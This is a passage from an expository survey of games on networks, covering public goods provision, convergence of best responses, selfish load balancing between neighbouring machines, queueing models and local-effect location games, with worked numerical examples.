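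The same mathematics covers mixtures of complements and substitutes. In a stylised model of crime, Bramoullé and colleagues consider two separate groups of three friends. Crime has less of a downside for a person whose friends commit it too, but total crime reduces everyone's gains. At one level of punishment, each of the six commits 0.041 units of crime. When punishment is harsher, the stable equilibria have each member of one group committing 0.042 units and the other group committing none. Total crime falls by almost half, but the remaining criminals are slightly more active.

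### Specialists and free riders

When δ is 1, a neighbour's unit is as good as one's own, and some equilibria can be built from maximal independent sets. A maximal independent set is a group of players in which no two are linked and every player outside the group is linked to at least one member. If everyone in the set gives 1 and everyone else gives 0, no contributor receives anything from neighbours and every other player receives at least 1, so the state is an equilibrium. On the star, the maximal independent sets are the centre alone and the four leaves together. Every network has such a set, since one can keep adding players who are not linked to any current member until none remain. Bramoullé and Kranton (2007) point out in *Public goods in networks* that every network therefore has an equilibrium where some contribute and others free ride.

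If a unit of a neighbour's effort replaces only a fraction δ of a unit of one's own, a free rider needs at least 1/δ neighbours who each contribute 1. Often no independent set of contributors, meaning one in which no two are neighbours, gives every free rider that many. On a line of four players with δ = 0.7, for example, each stable equilibrium has one end player contributing 1, its neighbour contributing nothing and the other two contributing about 0.59 each.

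Specialisation can benefit the group if contributors are linked to many others. When the centre of the star provides the good, one unit of spending gives everyone access to one unit. When the four leaves each provide one unit, the group spends four units, and only the centre has access to more than one. Each extra unit is worth less to the centre than it costs a leaf, so the group does better when the centre provides the good.

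Bramoullé and Kranton also find that a new link can reduce welfare, because it gives people more access to the good but less reason to provide it. Suppose a new link joins the centres of two such stars, each supplied by its centre. The centres will no longer both give 1. If one stops, its four leaves must each give 1, and the total provided rises from 2 units to 5. Only the centre that stopped has access to more than before, so the group is worse off if the extra units are worth little to that centre.

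### How quickly best responses settle

Misiak and Dziubiński (2026), in *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks*, study what happens when players in this game revise one at a time in random order. Let λ now be the lowest eigenvalue of the network formed by the players who give something in a stable equilibrium. Once play is close to that equilibrium, the remaining distance shrinks in the long run at least as fast as if each move multiplied it by

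1 − (1 + δλ)/n,

where n is the number of players. On the star with δ = 0.2, the factor is 0.88, so the distance roughly halves in every round of five moves. Convergence becomes very slow as δ approaches 1/|λ|. For two linked players, cutting the distance by a factor of 100 takes about 7 rounds if δ is 0.5 and about 460 if δ is 0.99.

The eigenvalues of the whole network do not determine how fast best responses converge. The star has the same eigenvalues as a ring of four with a fifth player unconnected, but in simulations convergence became much slower on the ring when δ was near 0.5, and not on the star. On the star, the centre already contributes nothing at that δ, so each leaf has no active neighbour and reaches its final amount in one move.

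Play can also seem to have settled when it has not. In a line of five players with δ = 0.99, the middle player may give nothing while the two players on each side adjust to each other. Those four players' contributions slowly approach 0.5025 each. The middle player then receives the equivalent of 0.995, just short of the 1 it wants, and begins to give a little. This sets off a "reshuffle" that ends with the first, third and fifth players giving 1 and the others nothing. Just before the reshuffle, no player could gain more than about 0.00001 by changing their contribution, so even a very close approximate equilibrium can be far from where play ends up. About 21% of 10,000 simulated runs on this line converged slowly.

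Misiak and Dziubiński also construct networks where one reshuffle triggers another. For any δ between 0.618 and 1, they can make the expected wait for the final set of contributors to form as long as they like by choosing a suitable network. The final set is also hard to predict. On a line with δ in this range, the number of stable equilibria grows by about 24% with each additional player.

### How far influence reaches

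A line of 100 players with δ = 0.5 has a unique equilibrium, in which the fiftieth player gives 0.495. If one more player joins at the far end, the players in the new equilibrium alternate between giving 1 and giving 0 along the whole line, and the fiftieth gives 0. With δ = 0.4, the effect of a change halves with each link, so the added player would alter the fiftieth player's amount by less than a trillionth.

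In *Stochastic Games on Large Sparse Graphs*, Neuman and Tuschmann (2026) give a general condition for influence to fade. Each player's payoff must be strongly concave in its own action, curving downwards at a rate of at least some γ > 0. If a one-unit change in the neighbours' average action changes the player's marginal payoff by at most ℓ, it changes the player's best response by at most ρ = ℓ/γ. The condition is that ρ is less than 1. The theory covers one-off games and games played over time with random shocks.

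Under this condition, best responses are a contraction. If everyone switches to a best response at once, the largest difference between players' actions in any two starting states shrinks by at least the factor ρ. Repeating this step leads to a single equilibrium, even with infinitely many players. If everyone starts at zero, then after k rounds each player is within ρᵏM of its equilibrium action, where M is the largest possible action. Information travels only one link per round, so nothing more than k − 1 links away has affected the player by then. Anything farther away can therefore change the player's equilibrium action only slightly.

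In the public-goods game, ρ is δ times the largest number of neighbours anyone has. The condition therefore holds on a line for δ below 0.5 and on the star for δ below 0.25, the value at which the centre stops giving. It can be stricter than the eigenvalue condition. On the prism, for example, it requires δ below 1/3, although the equilibrium is unique up to 1/2.

Neuman and Tuschmann use the same argument to show that distant players' actions are almost uncorrelated if their individual circumstances are independent. For two groups of players d links apart, the bound on the covariance shrinks in proportion to ρ^⌈d/2⌉. The exponent is about half the distance because information spreads outwards from both groups and meets in the middle.

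A player can then act well on local information. If it solves the game for everyone within k links and ignores the rest, its action is within 2ρᵏM of its equilibrium action. With ρ = 0.5 and M = 1, k = 8 brings the error below 0.01. If everybody does this, the result is an approximate equilibrium, and the most anyone could gain by changing their action also shrinks in proportion to ρᵏ. The hardness results for general graphical games therefore do not apply to these games.

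The amount of information needed depends on the network. Within 8 links of a player, counting the player itself, there are 17 players on a long line, 145 on a square grid, and 13,121 on a tree where everyone has four neighbours. With ρ = 0.9, the player would have to look 51 links away for the same guarantee. Observing actions can replace much of this information. If the player knows the exact equilibrium actions at the edge of a region, it can work out the actions inside without knowing anything about the players outside.

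### Knowing only one's own degree

In many networks, people do not know who is linked to whom, even nearby. In 2010, Andrea Galeotti and co-authors analysed players who know their own degree (the number of neighbours they have) and how common each degree is, but not their neighbours' degrees. Players with the same degree then behave alike. A player with more neighbours does at least as much as one with fewer if actions are complements, and no more if they are substitutes.

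When players know only their own degree, their wider position in the network doesn't affect their effort. In the 11-player network with a = 0.2, the bridge and the ordinary group members all have four links. With full knowledge of the network, the bridge chooses an effort of 8.33 and the ordinary members choose 7.78. If they knew only their own degree and treated each neighbour as a random draw from all the ends of links, they would all choose 7.86.

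With public goods, players also lose the ability to coordinate. Suppose the book in the best-shot game is worth 1 and costs 0.3, and four fifths of players have one neighbour while the rest have four. A random neighbour is then equally likely to have one neighbour or four. In the only equilibrium where players with the same degree act alike, those with one neighbour buy and those with four do not. If a player with one neighbour does not buy, it has a 50% chance of going without the book, so paying 0.3 is worthwhile. For a player with four neighbours, that chance is only 1 in 16, which is too low to justify the cost.

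If neighbours' degrees are independent, half of the buyers are linked to another buyer and have wasted their money, while 1 in 16 well-connected players has no access to the book. Neither happens in a pure equilibrium when players know the network. The equilibrium in which the centre of a star buys for all its leaves also disappears, because a leaf cannot tell that its only neighbour is a centre.

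## Load balancing between neighbouring machines

A user of a large computer network may know how busy neighbouring machines are but nothing about the rest. Berenbrink and colleagues study what happens when each user moves a job to a neighbouring machine whenever it is less crowded.

### The game and its potential function

There are m jobs on n machines, which form a connected network. The load of machine i is its number of jobs, Wᵢ, divided by its speed, sᵢ. Each job belongs to a selfish user who wants the lowest possible load. In each round the user sees the load of the job's own machine and of one neighbour, and can move the job only to that neighbour. Moving from i to j helps if (Wⱼ + 1)/sⱼ is less than Wᵢ/sᵢ. If all machines have speed 1, moving helps when j has at least two fewer jobs than i, so a state is an equilibrium exactly when the loads of linked machines differ by at most 1.

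A pure equilibrium always exists, because the game has a potential function and any state where it is lowest is an equilibrium. The function is the sum over all machines of

Wᵢ(Wᵢ + 1)/(2sᵢ).

Berenbrink and colleagues leave out the 2 in their formula, which doubles the function without changing where it is lowest. With the 2 included, the first job on machine i contributes 1/sᵢ to the potential, the second 2/sᵢ and so on. A move from i to j removes the last contribution on i, Wᵢ/sᵢ, and adds (Wⱼ + 1)/sⱼ on j. These are the mover's old and new loads, so the potential changes by the same amount as the mover's load. For example, two machines of speed 1 with 10 and 2 jobs have a potential of 55 + 3 = 58. If one job moves from the first machine to the second, they have 9 and 3 jobs and the potential is 45 + 6 = 51. The potential falls by 7, and the mover's load also falls by 7, from 10 to 3.

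The stacks also limit how far jobs need to travel. Feuilloley, Hirvonen and Suomela (2015), in *Locally Optimal Load Balancing*, point out that if machines always move their top job, that job lands at a lower height each time. If no machine starts with more than L jobs, no job can move more than L times. So there is always an equilibrium in which every job is within L links of where it started, however large the network.

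### How uneven an equilibrium can be

The earlier example of five machines in a row extends to any length. Ten identical machines with 1, 2, 3, ..., 10 jobs are also in equilibrium, although an even split of the 55 jobs would put 5 or 6 on each machine.

Because neighbours' loads differ by at most 1, the loads of the busiest and least busy machines differ by at most the network's diameter, however many jobs there are. If every machine in the row had 1,000 more jobs, the state would still be an equilibrium, but the busiest machine would have only 0.4% more jobs than the average.

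The imbalance can be much worse when jobs are scarce. Suppose 45 idle machines extend the row beyond the machine with one job. No job moves, because a job alone on its machine gains nothing by moving to an empty one. One machine therefore keeps ten jobs, although each of the 55 machines could have had one. If assignments are judged by the load of the busiest machine, the price of anarchy is that load in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest load possible. It is at least 10 on this row, and the same construction gives a ratio of about √(2n) on a row of n machines.

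### Jobs that can reach more machines

If every job can reach every machine, and all jobs and machines are identical, the numbers of jobs on any two machines differ by at most one in equilibrium, so the load is as even as possible. Equilibria can again be inefficient when jobs differ in size. Suppose one machine has two jobs of size 2 and another has two of size 1, so the loads are 4 and 2. This is an equilibrium, because a large job that moved would still face a load of 4. Putting one large and one small job on each machine would reduce the maximum load to 3.

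The ratio of 4/3 is the worst possible for pure equilibria on two identical machines. If the busier machine, with load L, has only one job, no arrangement has a lower maximum load. If it has two or more, the smallest has size at most L/2 and would move unless the other machine's load were at least L/2. The average load is then at least 3L/4, so the busiest machine in any arrangement has load at least 3L/4.

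Randomising can increase the highest load. If two jobs of size 1 each choose between two machines by tossing a coin, they choose the same machine half the time, so the expected highest load is 1.5, compared with 1 if the jobs were on separate machines. *Price of Anarchy of Multi-Stage Machine Scheduling Games* (2025) collects the classic bounds. It gives 3/2 for two identical machines but lists this under pure equilibria, where the argument above rules out anything over 4/3. For two machines with different speeds, it gives the golden ratio, about 1.62.

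If a job's size can depend on the machine in any way, there is no limit to how much worse an equilibrium can be than the best assignment. Suppose job A has size 0.01 on the first machine and 1 on the second, and job B the reverse. If each job is on the machine where its size is 1, each faces a load of 1 and would face 1.01 by moving, so neither moves. Swapping them would reduce both loads to 0.01. Replacing 0.01 with a smaller size makes the ratio of equilibrium load to best load arbitrarily large.

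In another model, each job can use only certain machines. Elsässer, Gairing and colleagues study identical jobs that can each use two fixed machines in *A Simple Graph-Theoretic Model for Selfish Restricted Scheduling*. They draw each job as a link between its two machines, whereas in a graphical game the players are the nodes. They prove that the price of anarchy for pure equilibria is of order log m/log log m in the worst case, where m is now the number of machines.

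A tree shows why the ratio of the largest load in equilibrium to the largest load in the best arrangement grows so slowly with the number of machines. Each job can run on the machine at either end of its link. If a machine has five jobs in equilibrium, the machine at the other end of each job's link must have at least four. For each of those four jobs, another machine must have at least three, and so on down to empty machines. If all these machines are different and have the minimum number of jobs, there are 326 of them. Moving every job to the other end of its link would leave at most one job on each machine, so the ratio is 5. By comparison, a row of 325 machines has an equilibrium with a ratio of 25 when jobs can move only to neighbouring machines. In that game the best arrangement may put a job anywhere in the network, but an equilibrium rules out only gains from a single step.

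### Moving without a coordinator

Users who all move at once can overshoot. Suppose two linked machines have 10 and 2 jobs, and every user who would gain from moving does so. All ten jobs move, so the loads become 0 and 12, then 12 and 0, and so on forever. In *Convergence Time to Nash Equilibrium in Load Balancing*, Even-Dar, Kesselman and Mansour avoid this with a controller that lets one job move at a time. Berenbrink and colleagues instead have users randomise, so no controller is needed.

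In each round, every user picks one neighbouring machine at random. If moving there would help, the user moves the job with probability

[deg(i)/max(deg(i), deg(j))] × (Lᵢ − Lⱼ)/[α(1/sᵢ + 1/sⱼ)Wᵢ],

where deg is a machine's degree, L is its load, and α is four times the highest speed in the network.

Suppose two neighbours on a ring of identical machines have 10 and 2 jobs. They have the same degree, so the first factor is 1, and a user who picks the less loaded machine moves there with probability (10 − 2)/(4 × 2 × 10) = 0.1. Each of the ten users on the busier machine picks this neighbour with probability one half, because every machine on the ring has two neighbours. The expected number of jobs that cross the link is therefore 10 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

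Dividing by Wᵢ keeps large numbers of users from moving at once. If the loads were 1,000 and 992, each user who picked the emptier machine would move with probability 0.001, and the expected flow would again be half a job. Without the degree factor, a machine with many neighbours could receive too many jobs at once. In a star with four leaves, for example, every user on a leaf must pick the centre. A smaller α makes users more likely to move. For identical machines, Berenbrink and colleagues later use α = 3, which raises the probability in the ring example from 0.1 to 0.13.

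### How the network determines the speed

The expected flow along a link is proportional to the difference in load, so large imbalances shrink by roughly a constant fraction in each round. The number of rounds therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of jobs. The fraction depends on how large the differences between neighbours are for a given imbalance across the whole network.

This is what the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian measures. The Laplacian is a matrix with each machine's degree on the diagonal, −1 for each pair of linked machines and 0 elsewhere. Its smallest eigenvalue is always 0. The second-smallest, λ₂, is the lowest possible value of the following ratio, for any uneven loads:

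(the sum over links of the squared difference in load) / (the sum over machines of the squared distance from the average load).

In the row with loads from 1 to 10, each of the nine links joins machines whose loads differ by 1, so the numerator is 9. The denominator is 82.5, so the ratio is 0.11, close to the row's λ₂ of 0.098. If all ten machines were linked to one another, the same loads would give a numerator of 825 and a ratio of 10. The loads are equally uneven in both cases, but users in the row have fewer and smaller differences to react to.

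*Distributed Selfish Load Balancing with Weights and Speeds* (Adolphs and Berenbrink, 2011) uses λ₂ to bound the expected number of rounds. For identical machines, the bound is of order (Δ/λ₂) · ln(m/n) for an approximate equilibrium and nΔ²/λ₂ for an exact one, where Δ is the highest degree in the network. The table gives the results for four networks, with examples for 1,024 machines that leave out constant factors.

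| Network | Approximate equilibrium | With 1,024 machines | Exact equilibrium | With 1,024 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | ln(m/n) | 1 × ln(m/n) | n² | 1 million |
| Hypercube | ln(n) · ln(m/n) | 7 × ln(m/n) | n · ln²(n) | 49,000 |
| Torus | n · ln(m/n) | 1,024 × ln(m/n) | n² | 1 million |
| Ring | n² · ln(m/n) | 1 million × ln(m/n) | n³ | 1.1 billion |

A torus is a square grid whose opposite edges are joined. In a hypercube, each machine has a label made of zeros and ones, and its neighbours are the machines whose labels differ from its own in one digit. In a hypercube of 1,024 machines, each machine has ten neighbours and no two are more than ten links apart.

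These are upper bounds, so the complete graph may not actually take longer than the hypercube to reach an exact equilibrium. They are much lower than the first bounds for this protocol, which were n⁵ for the ring and n⁶ for the complete graph. For machines with different speeds, Berenbrink and colleagues had relied on one link having a large difference in load, whereas Adolphs and Berenbrink account for the differences on all links.

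The results showing quick convergence to approximate equilibria require many jobs. To guarantee a state in which no job can cut its load by more than a tenth, the theorem requires at least 152n³ jobs on n identical machines, or 152,000 jobs on ten machines. With fewer jobs, the loads still become fairly even in the same time, but the theorem does not guarantee that they are this close to an equilibrium.

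The last stage is slow because users with little to gain rarely move. If two neighbours on a ring have 3 jobs and 1, the expected flow between them is an eighth of a job per round. Chance also matters more at this stage. Users decide independently, so too many may move at once, which can increase the imbalance for a while. Berenbrink and colleagues account for this by calculating the variance of the number of jobs that move, and show that the potential still falls on average until the state is an equilibrium.

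### Faster machines and heavier jobs

A user may prefer a faster machine even if it has more jobs. Suppose a machine of speed 1 has 4 jobs and a neighbour of speed 3 has 9. Their loads (jobs divided by speed) are 4 and 3. If one job moves from the slower machine to the faster one, the load it faces falls from 4 to 10/3, so its user gains.

Differences in speed make the protocol slower, because α rises with the highest speed. No user moves with a probability above 1/(4 × the highest speed), even from a full, slow machine to an empty, fast one. Adolphs and Berenbrink's bound on the time to reach an approximate equilibrium grows with the square of the highest speed, and their bound for an exact equilibrium grows with its fourth power, if all speeds are whole numbers. If speeds can be arbitrary fractions, reaching an exact equilibrium can take arbitrarily long.

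Jobs with different weights are harder to balance because the same difference in load can make moving worthwhile for a light job but not for a heavy one. Berenbrink and colleagues prove that their protocol for weighted jobs reaches an exact equilibrium on identical machines, but their bound on the time this takes grows with the cube of the total weight rather than logarithmically. Adolphs and Berenbrink recover logarithmic growth by letting a job move only if the difference in load would justify moving a job of the maximum weight, 1. Under this rule, if two identical neighbours have loads of 5 and 4.5, a job of weight 0.1 on the first stays there even though it would gain by moving, so the final state is only an approximate equilibrium.

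When jobs have different weights, the order of moves also affects how many moves are needed. Even-Dar and colleagues consider identical machines that every job can reach, where a controller chooses which job moves next. If the controller always picks the heaviest job that would benefit from moving, and that job goes to the best machine, the process ends after at most one move per job. If it always picks the lightest, the number of moves can be exponential. With 1,000 jobs on 11 machines, the first rule needs at most 1,000 moves, while the second needs at least about 10¹³ in the worst case.

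### Machines that cooperate

In older methods, the machines cooperate to decide where jobs go. In diffusion, each machine compares its load with those of all its neighbours and sends part of the difference to those with less. In matching methods, machines form pairs and each pair averages its load. If work is perfectly divisible, cooperating machines even out the load completely, at a rate that depends on the network's eigenvalues. Adolphs and Berenbrink describe their game as a selfish version of diffusion because its expected flow follows the same pattern.

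When jobs can't be split, the result depends on what a pair of machines does with an odd job. If it always stays where it is, the row with loads from 1 to 10 is stuck even though the machines cooperate. *(Almost) Perfect Discrete Iterative Load Balancing* (Berenbrink, Elsässer and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a coin toss to decide which machine in the pair gets the odd job. In a row of three machines with loads 1, 2 and 3, the coin may change the first two loads to 2 and 1, after which the last two machines average 1 and 3 to get 2 each. The first step moves a job from a machine with two jobs to a machine with one, so that job still faces a load of 2. A selfish user who moves only for a gain would never take that step, so the row would stay uneven.

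On any connected network, this method provably brings all loads within 3 of one another with high probability. The number of rounds it needs is of the same order as the standard bound for divisible work. The best earlier result with the same speed guaranteed only that loads would differ by at most a large, unspecified constant, and it applied only to networks where every machine has the same number of neighbours. By contrast, a selfish equilibrium on a row of 1,000 machines can have a difference of 999 between the largest and smallest loads.

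Balancing the load across a whole network can take a long time, because jobs or information may have to cross all of it. Feuilloley and colleagues note that bringing all loads within 1 of each other takes, in the worst case, a number of rounds proportional to the number of machines. An equilibrium requires only that neighbours' loads be within 1 of each other. They show that cooperating machines can reach one in a time that depends on the highest initial load L and the highest degree, but not on the number of machines. On a row or ring, the time is proportional to L.

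Simple averaging between pairs is slower. Suppose every machine in the left half of a long row has L jobs and every machine in the right half has none. To reach an equilibrium, the jobs must spread over roughly L machines, which takes on the order of L³ moves of a single job between neighbours. The loads never rise from left to right, so the differences between neighbours add up to at most L, and averaging moves at most half of each difference. So at most L/2 jobs can move in a round, and the process takes on the order of L² rounds.

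### Jobs that keep arriving

In many systems, jobs arrive continuously, and each chooses a machine once and leaves after being served. In the supermarket model on a network, each arriving job joins the shortest queue among the server where it arrives and that server's neighbours. Fernley and Gerencsér (2025), in *The Supermarket Model on a Dynamic Regular Hypergraph*, ask how long the longest queue becomes. On a fixed network where each of n servers has a bounded number of neighbours, the longest queue is of order log n. If each job instead compares a few servers drawn afresh from the whole system, the longest queue is of order log log n. For a million servers, using natural logarithms, log n is about 14 and log log n is about 2.6.

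The difference arises because a whole neighbourhood can fill up by chance, and jobs that arrive there cannot join queues elsewhere. When each job samples queues afresh, it joins a long queue only if every queue in its sample is at least as long, which is very unlikely when few queues are that long.

Fernley and Gerencsér study a compromise in which servers belong to small groups and occasionally swap places with servers in other groups. Jobs join the shortest queue in the group where they arrive. If each server initiates κ swaps in the average time it takes to serve a job, and κ is large, the longest queue is of order

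log log n + log n/log κ.

Swapping faster no longer improves the order of magnitude once the second term is no larger than the first. With a million servers, this happens at a κ of about 190, ignoring constant factors. The proof covers only low job arrival rates, so the result may not describe a system close to capacity.

Adding links is another remedy, but it may take a great many. Fernley and Gerencsér cite a result that a fixed random network of n servers behaves like one in which every job has access to every queue, provided the average number of links per server grows faster than √n · log n. For a million servers, √n · log n is about 14,000. Checking that many queues for each job would take a lot of work, so *Supermarket Model on Graphs* (2017) considers a rule that checks only the queue at the server where a job arrives and those at a fixed number of its neighbours, chosen at random.

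Several papers from 2026 study models in which jobs arrive but are never completed, so the load only accumulates. In *Online Graph Balancing and the Power of Two Choices* (2026), each job arrives at a random link of the network and must go to one of the two machines at the link's ends. For any network with n machines and n arrivals, some rule keeps the expected highest load within a factor of order log log n of the lowest possible with hindsight, without using any information about later jobs. *Sharper Bounds for Graphical Two-Choice Allocation* (2026) leaves open whether the best achievable bound on a ring is of order log n.

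Averaging also balances loads less closely when new load keeps arriving. *Dynamic Averaging on Regular Graphs* (2026) covers this case for networks where every machine has the same fixed number of neighbours. The difference between the highest and lowest loads is at most of order √n, where n is the number of machines, and it can be that large on a ring. For 1,000 machines, √n is about 32, whereas machines can reach a difference of 3 when no new jobs arrive.

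### Recent models without links between machines

Much of the recent work on selfish load balancing drops the restriction to neighbours. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Distributed Load Balancing* (Fardno and Etesami, 2025) studies a game in which each player can split a job among all the servers. A player's best response is to add work to the servers with the shortest waits until those waits are equal. The game has a potential function, and play reaches a pure equilibrium after each player makes one best response. The paper also studies a version in which jobs keep arriving and unfinished work carries over to the next round. In this version, best responses balance the load in a time that grows polynomially with the size of the game.

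*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives its agents access to every server, so no network restricts where they can send work. Each agent receives a stream of work and learns how to divide it among the servers, with only partial and noisy information about how busy they are.

*The Fixed-Server Locality Gap of Count–Load Assignment Games* (Li and Ma, 2026) replaces links with a set of allowed servers for each job, which may include the user's own device. A server's cost is proportional to its number of jobs multiplied by their total size. Each user's cost is the amount by which their job raises the total cost. The total cost is therefore a potential function, and the best assignment is an equilibrium, but other equilibria can be much worse.

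Suppose there is one server, 100 light jobs of size 1 and one heavy job of size 10,000. Running a light job on its user's own device costs 199, and running the heavy one there costs 1,010,100. If all the light jobs are on the server, its cost is 100 × 100 = 10,000. Removing one would lower this cost by 199, so its user has no reason to withdraw it. Adding the heavy job would raise the server's cost to 101 × 10,100 = 1,020,100, an increase of 1,010,100, so its user has no reason to move it there. The total cost in this equilibrium is 1,020,100. If the heavy job had the server to itself and the light ones ran on their users' devices, the total would be 29,900, about a thirty-fourth as much. No user can bring about this arrangement alone, because the heavy job would add a large amount to the server's cost until most of the light ones had left.

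Li and Ma prove that with at most M servers, the price of anarchy grows as κ^(1 − 2^(−M)), where κ is now the ratio of the largest job size to the smallest. The exponent is 1/2 for one server, 3/4 for two and 7/8 for three. If κ is 10,000, raising it to these exponents gives 100, 1,000 and about 3,200, before constant factors. The worst cases use job sizes and menus chosen to produce bad equilibria. Li and Ma also found inefficient equilibria when they checked every assignment in 2,800 small artificial games, but they do not claim that such equilibria are common in real systems.

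## Choosing a place when nearby crowding matters

In the local-effect games of Leyton-Brown and Tennenholtz, agents can choose any spot and the links determine whose crowding affects them, whereas in load balancing the links restrict where a job can go. Each agent's loss is the sum of the effect of crowding on its own spot and a spillover from each adjacent spot. The spillover rises with the number of agents on the adjacent spot. If one spot affects another, the second must also affect the first, though the two spillovers may differ.

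### Four sellers on a beach

Suppose four ice-cream sellers choose among three spots in a row. Each wants to minimise their crowding, which is the number of sellers on their spot (including themselves) plus half the number on each adjacent spot. If two stand at each end and none in the middle, each has a crowding of 2. Moving to the middle would raise a seller's crowding to 1 + 3/2 = 2.5, and moving to the other end would raise it to 3, so this arrangement is an equilibrium.

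The game has a potential function, which is the sum over spots of nᵢ(nᵢ + 1)/2, plus half the sum over adjacent pairs of nᵢnⱼ, where nᵢ is the number of sellers at spot i. The first part is the same as in load balancing with identical machines, and the second accounts for spillovers. The potential is 6 when the sellers are split 2, 0, 2, 6.5 for 2, 1, 1 and its mirror image, and at least 7 for every other arrangement. If the middle seller in 2, 1, 1 joins the single seller at the end, that seller's cost falls from 2.5 to 2 and the potential falls from 6.5 to 6. The split 2, 0, 2 is the only equilibrium, apart from who stands where, because in every other arrangement some seller can lower their cost by moving.

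### Which games have a potential function

Leyton-Brown and Tennenholtz prove that a local-effect game has a potential function if any of these conditions holds:

- There are fewer than three spots.
- No spot affects any other.
- All spillovers are linear, and equal in both directions between any two spots. The cost of crowding on one's own spot can take any form.
- Every spot is adjacent to every other, and each spot has the same effect on all the others. These effects need not be linear.

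They also state that no other local-effect game has a potential, which is almost right. When every spot is adjacent to every other, a spillover can be the sum of a symmetric linear part and a part that is the same for all the other spots. Each part has a potential, and the sum of the two is a potential for the whole game, although the game meets none of the four conditions.

Most other local-effect games, like matching pennies, have no potential because the movers' cost changes do not cancel out over a cycle of moves. Suppose spots B and C are adjacent and A is adjacent to neither. Each seller on a spot adds 1 to the cost of everyone there, and n sellers on B add n² to the cost of each seller on C, and vice versa. At the start, A has one seller, B has none and C has two.

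1. The seller at A moves to B, and its cost rises from 1 to 5.
2. A seller at C moves to A, and its cost falls from 3 to 1.
3. The seller at B moves to C, and its cost stays at 2.

The changes add up to 2, yet each spot has as many sellers as before because two sellers have swapped places. A second round swaps them back, so a potential would have to be 4 higher in the same state, which is impossible. In general, the total change over one round is the extra cost that the last seller at C imposes on B, minus the extra cost that one more seller at B imposes on C. This is zero for all numbers of sellers only if every additional seller adds the same cost, whether from C to B or from B to C.

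Harks, Klimm and Matuschke (2020), in *Pure Nash Equilibria in Resource Graph Games*, study players who can occupy several places at once, as a chain of shops does. They show that a pure equilibrium is guaranteed for every choice of available sets of places only if spillovers between places are linear and symmetric. If players also differ in size, so that a large shop crowds its surroundings more than a small one, the harm from crowding at a player's own place must be linear too. The only exception is a class of games without spillovers, where that harm is exponential.

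### Equilibria without a potential function

A game without a potential function may or may not have a pure equilibrium. Leyton-Brown and Tennenholtz found a game with three spots and 11 agents that has none. The cost of crowding on one's own spot is 2.79n at A, 4.72n at B and 1.5n at C. The spillovers are equal in both directions but logarithmic: 0.64 ln(n + 1) between A and B, 0.32 ln(n + 1) between A and C, and 2.77 ln(n + 1) between B and C. Best responses can go round in a circle:

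| Agents at A, B, C | Profitable move | Mover's cost before | Mover's cost after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 7 | A to B | 11.83 | 11.37 |
| 3, 1, 7 | C to A | 12.86 | 12.23 |
| 4, 1, 6 | B to C | 11.14 | 11.02 |

An agent at B lowers the payoffs of those at C enough that one of them moves to A. The agent at B then prefers to move to C because fewer agents are there, and an agent at A finds B attractive again.

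Leyton-Brown and Tennenholtz also prove that, even without a potential function, two conditions guarantee a pure equilibrium in which no two occupied spots are adjacent. The agents on a spot must harm those on adjacent spots at least as much as they harm each other, and each additional agent must add no more harm than the one before. In the proof, agents arrive one at a time and choose the best spot. A newcomer beside an occupied spot would suffer at least as much from the agents there as they suffer from each other, so it does no worse to join them. Its arrival then doesn't affect agents on the other occupied spots.

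Such an equilibrium can be poor. If a seller next door counts as much as one on the same spot, the four ice-cream sellers can still stand two at each end and bear 2 each. But all four standing in the middle and bearing 4 each is also an equilibrium, because a seller who moved to an end would still bear 1 + 3 = 4.

Leyton-Brown and Tennenholtz simulated best responses on five networks, with logarithmic costs and agents spread evenly at the start. On a five-by-five grid with 200 agents, play settled with 15 or 16 agents at each corner, 7 on each spot next to a corner and 9 in the middle of each edge. The centre had 7 agents and the other inner spots had 5 each. Corners are attractive because they have only two neighbours, and the centre attracts more agents than the spots around it because those spots are relatively empty. On the network where play took longest to settle, only 34% of the agents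 moved, and the number of moves grew roughly in line with the number of agents.

### The difficulty of finding an equilibrium

These quick results do not extend to all local-effect games. *On the Complexity of Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria in Congestion and Local-Effect Games* (Dunkel and Schulz, 2006) proves that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete, even if spillovers are equal in both directions. If the spillovers are also linear, an equilibrium always exists, but finding one is PLS-complete. PLS is a class of search problems where the goal is to find a state that no single small change can improve, and nobody knows a fast algorithm for its hardest members.

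The proof starts from a logic problem with weighted clauses, where the task is to find an assignment such that flipping any one variable doesn't raise the total weight of satisfied clauses. Each variable becomes a pair of spots, one for "true" and one for "false". Very high penalties keep exactly one player on each pair. The spillovers represent the clause weights, so a player gains by switching spots within the pair exactly when flipping the variable raises the total weight.

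In some games, therefore, even the shortest sequence of profitable moves to an equilibrium is exponentially long from some starting points. Every move lowers the potential, but the decreases can be so small that a very large number of moves is needed.

Dunkel and Schulz also bound the price of stability, which is the total cost in the best equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. It is at most 2 if all costs are linear and spillovers are symmetric. In these games, the potential is always between half the total cost and the full total cost. The state with the lowest potential is an equilibrium, and its total cost is at most twice its potential. That potential is no higher than the potential of the state with the lowest total cost, which is no higher than that state's total cost. The price of anarchy, which uses the worst equilibrium instead, has no upper limit.

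### Crowds instead of individuals

In *Nonatomic Non-Cooperative Neighbourhood Balancing Games*, Auger, Cohen and Lobstein (2023) replace individual agents with a crowd that can divide in any proportion, like visitors to a large beach. In an equilibrium, all occupied places have the same cost, and no empty place has a lower cost. They adapt Nash's proof to show that an equilibrium exists whenever costs are continuous. The 11-agent game would therefore have an equilibrium if its agents were infinitely divisible.

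If payoffs don't vary continuously with how the crowd is distributed, an equilibrium may not exist. Suppose place A always gives a payoff of −1, while place B gives −2 when less than half the crowd is at A and 0 otherwise. There is no equilibrium, because people at B want to move to A when less than half the crowd is there, and people at A want to move to B otherwise.

Auger and colleagues work out equilibria on rows of places where each person minimises the share of the crowd at their own place plus α times the share at each adjacent place. With three places and α = 1/4, the shares are 37.5%, 25% and 37.5%. If α is at least 1/2 but below 1, the middle is empty and each end has half the crowd. With ten places and α = 1/2, the only equilibrium has shares, in thirtieths, of 5, 1, 4, 2, 3, 3, 2, 4, 1 and 5. Adding an eleventh place at the end changes the pattern along the whole row, with a sixth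 of the crowd on each odd-numbered place and nobody on the others.

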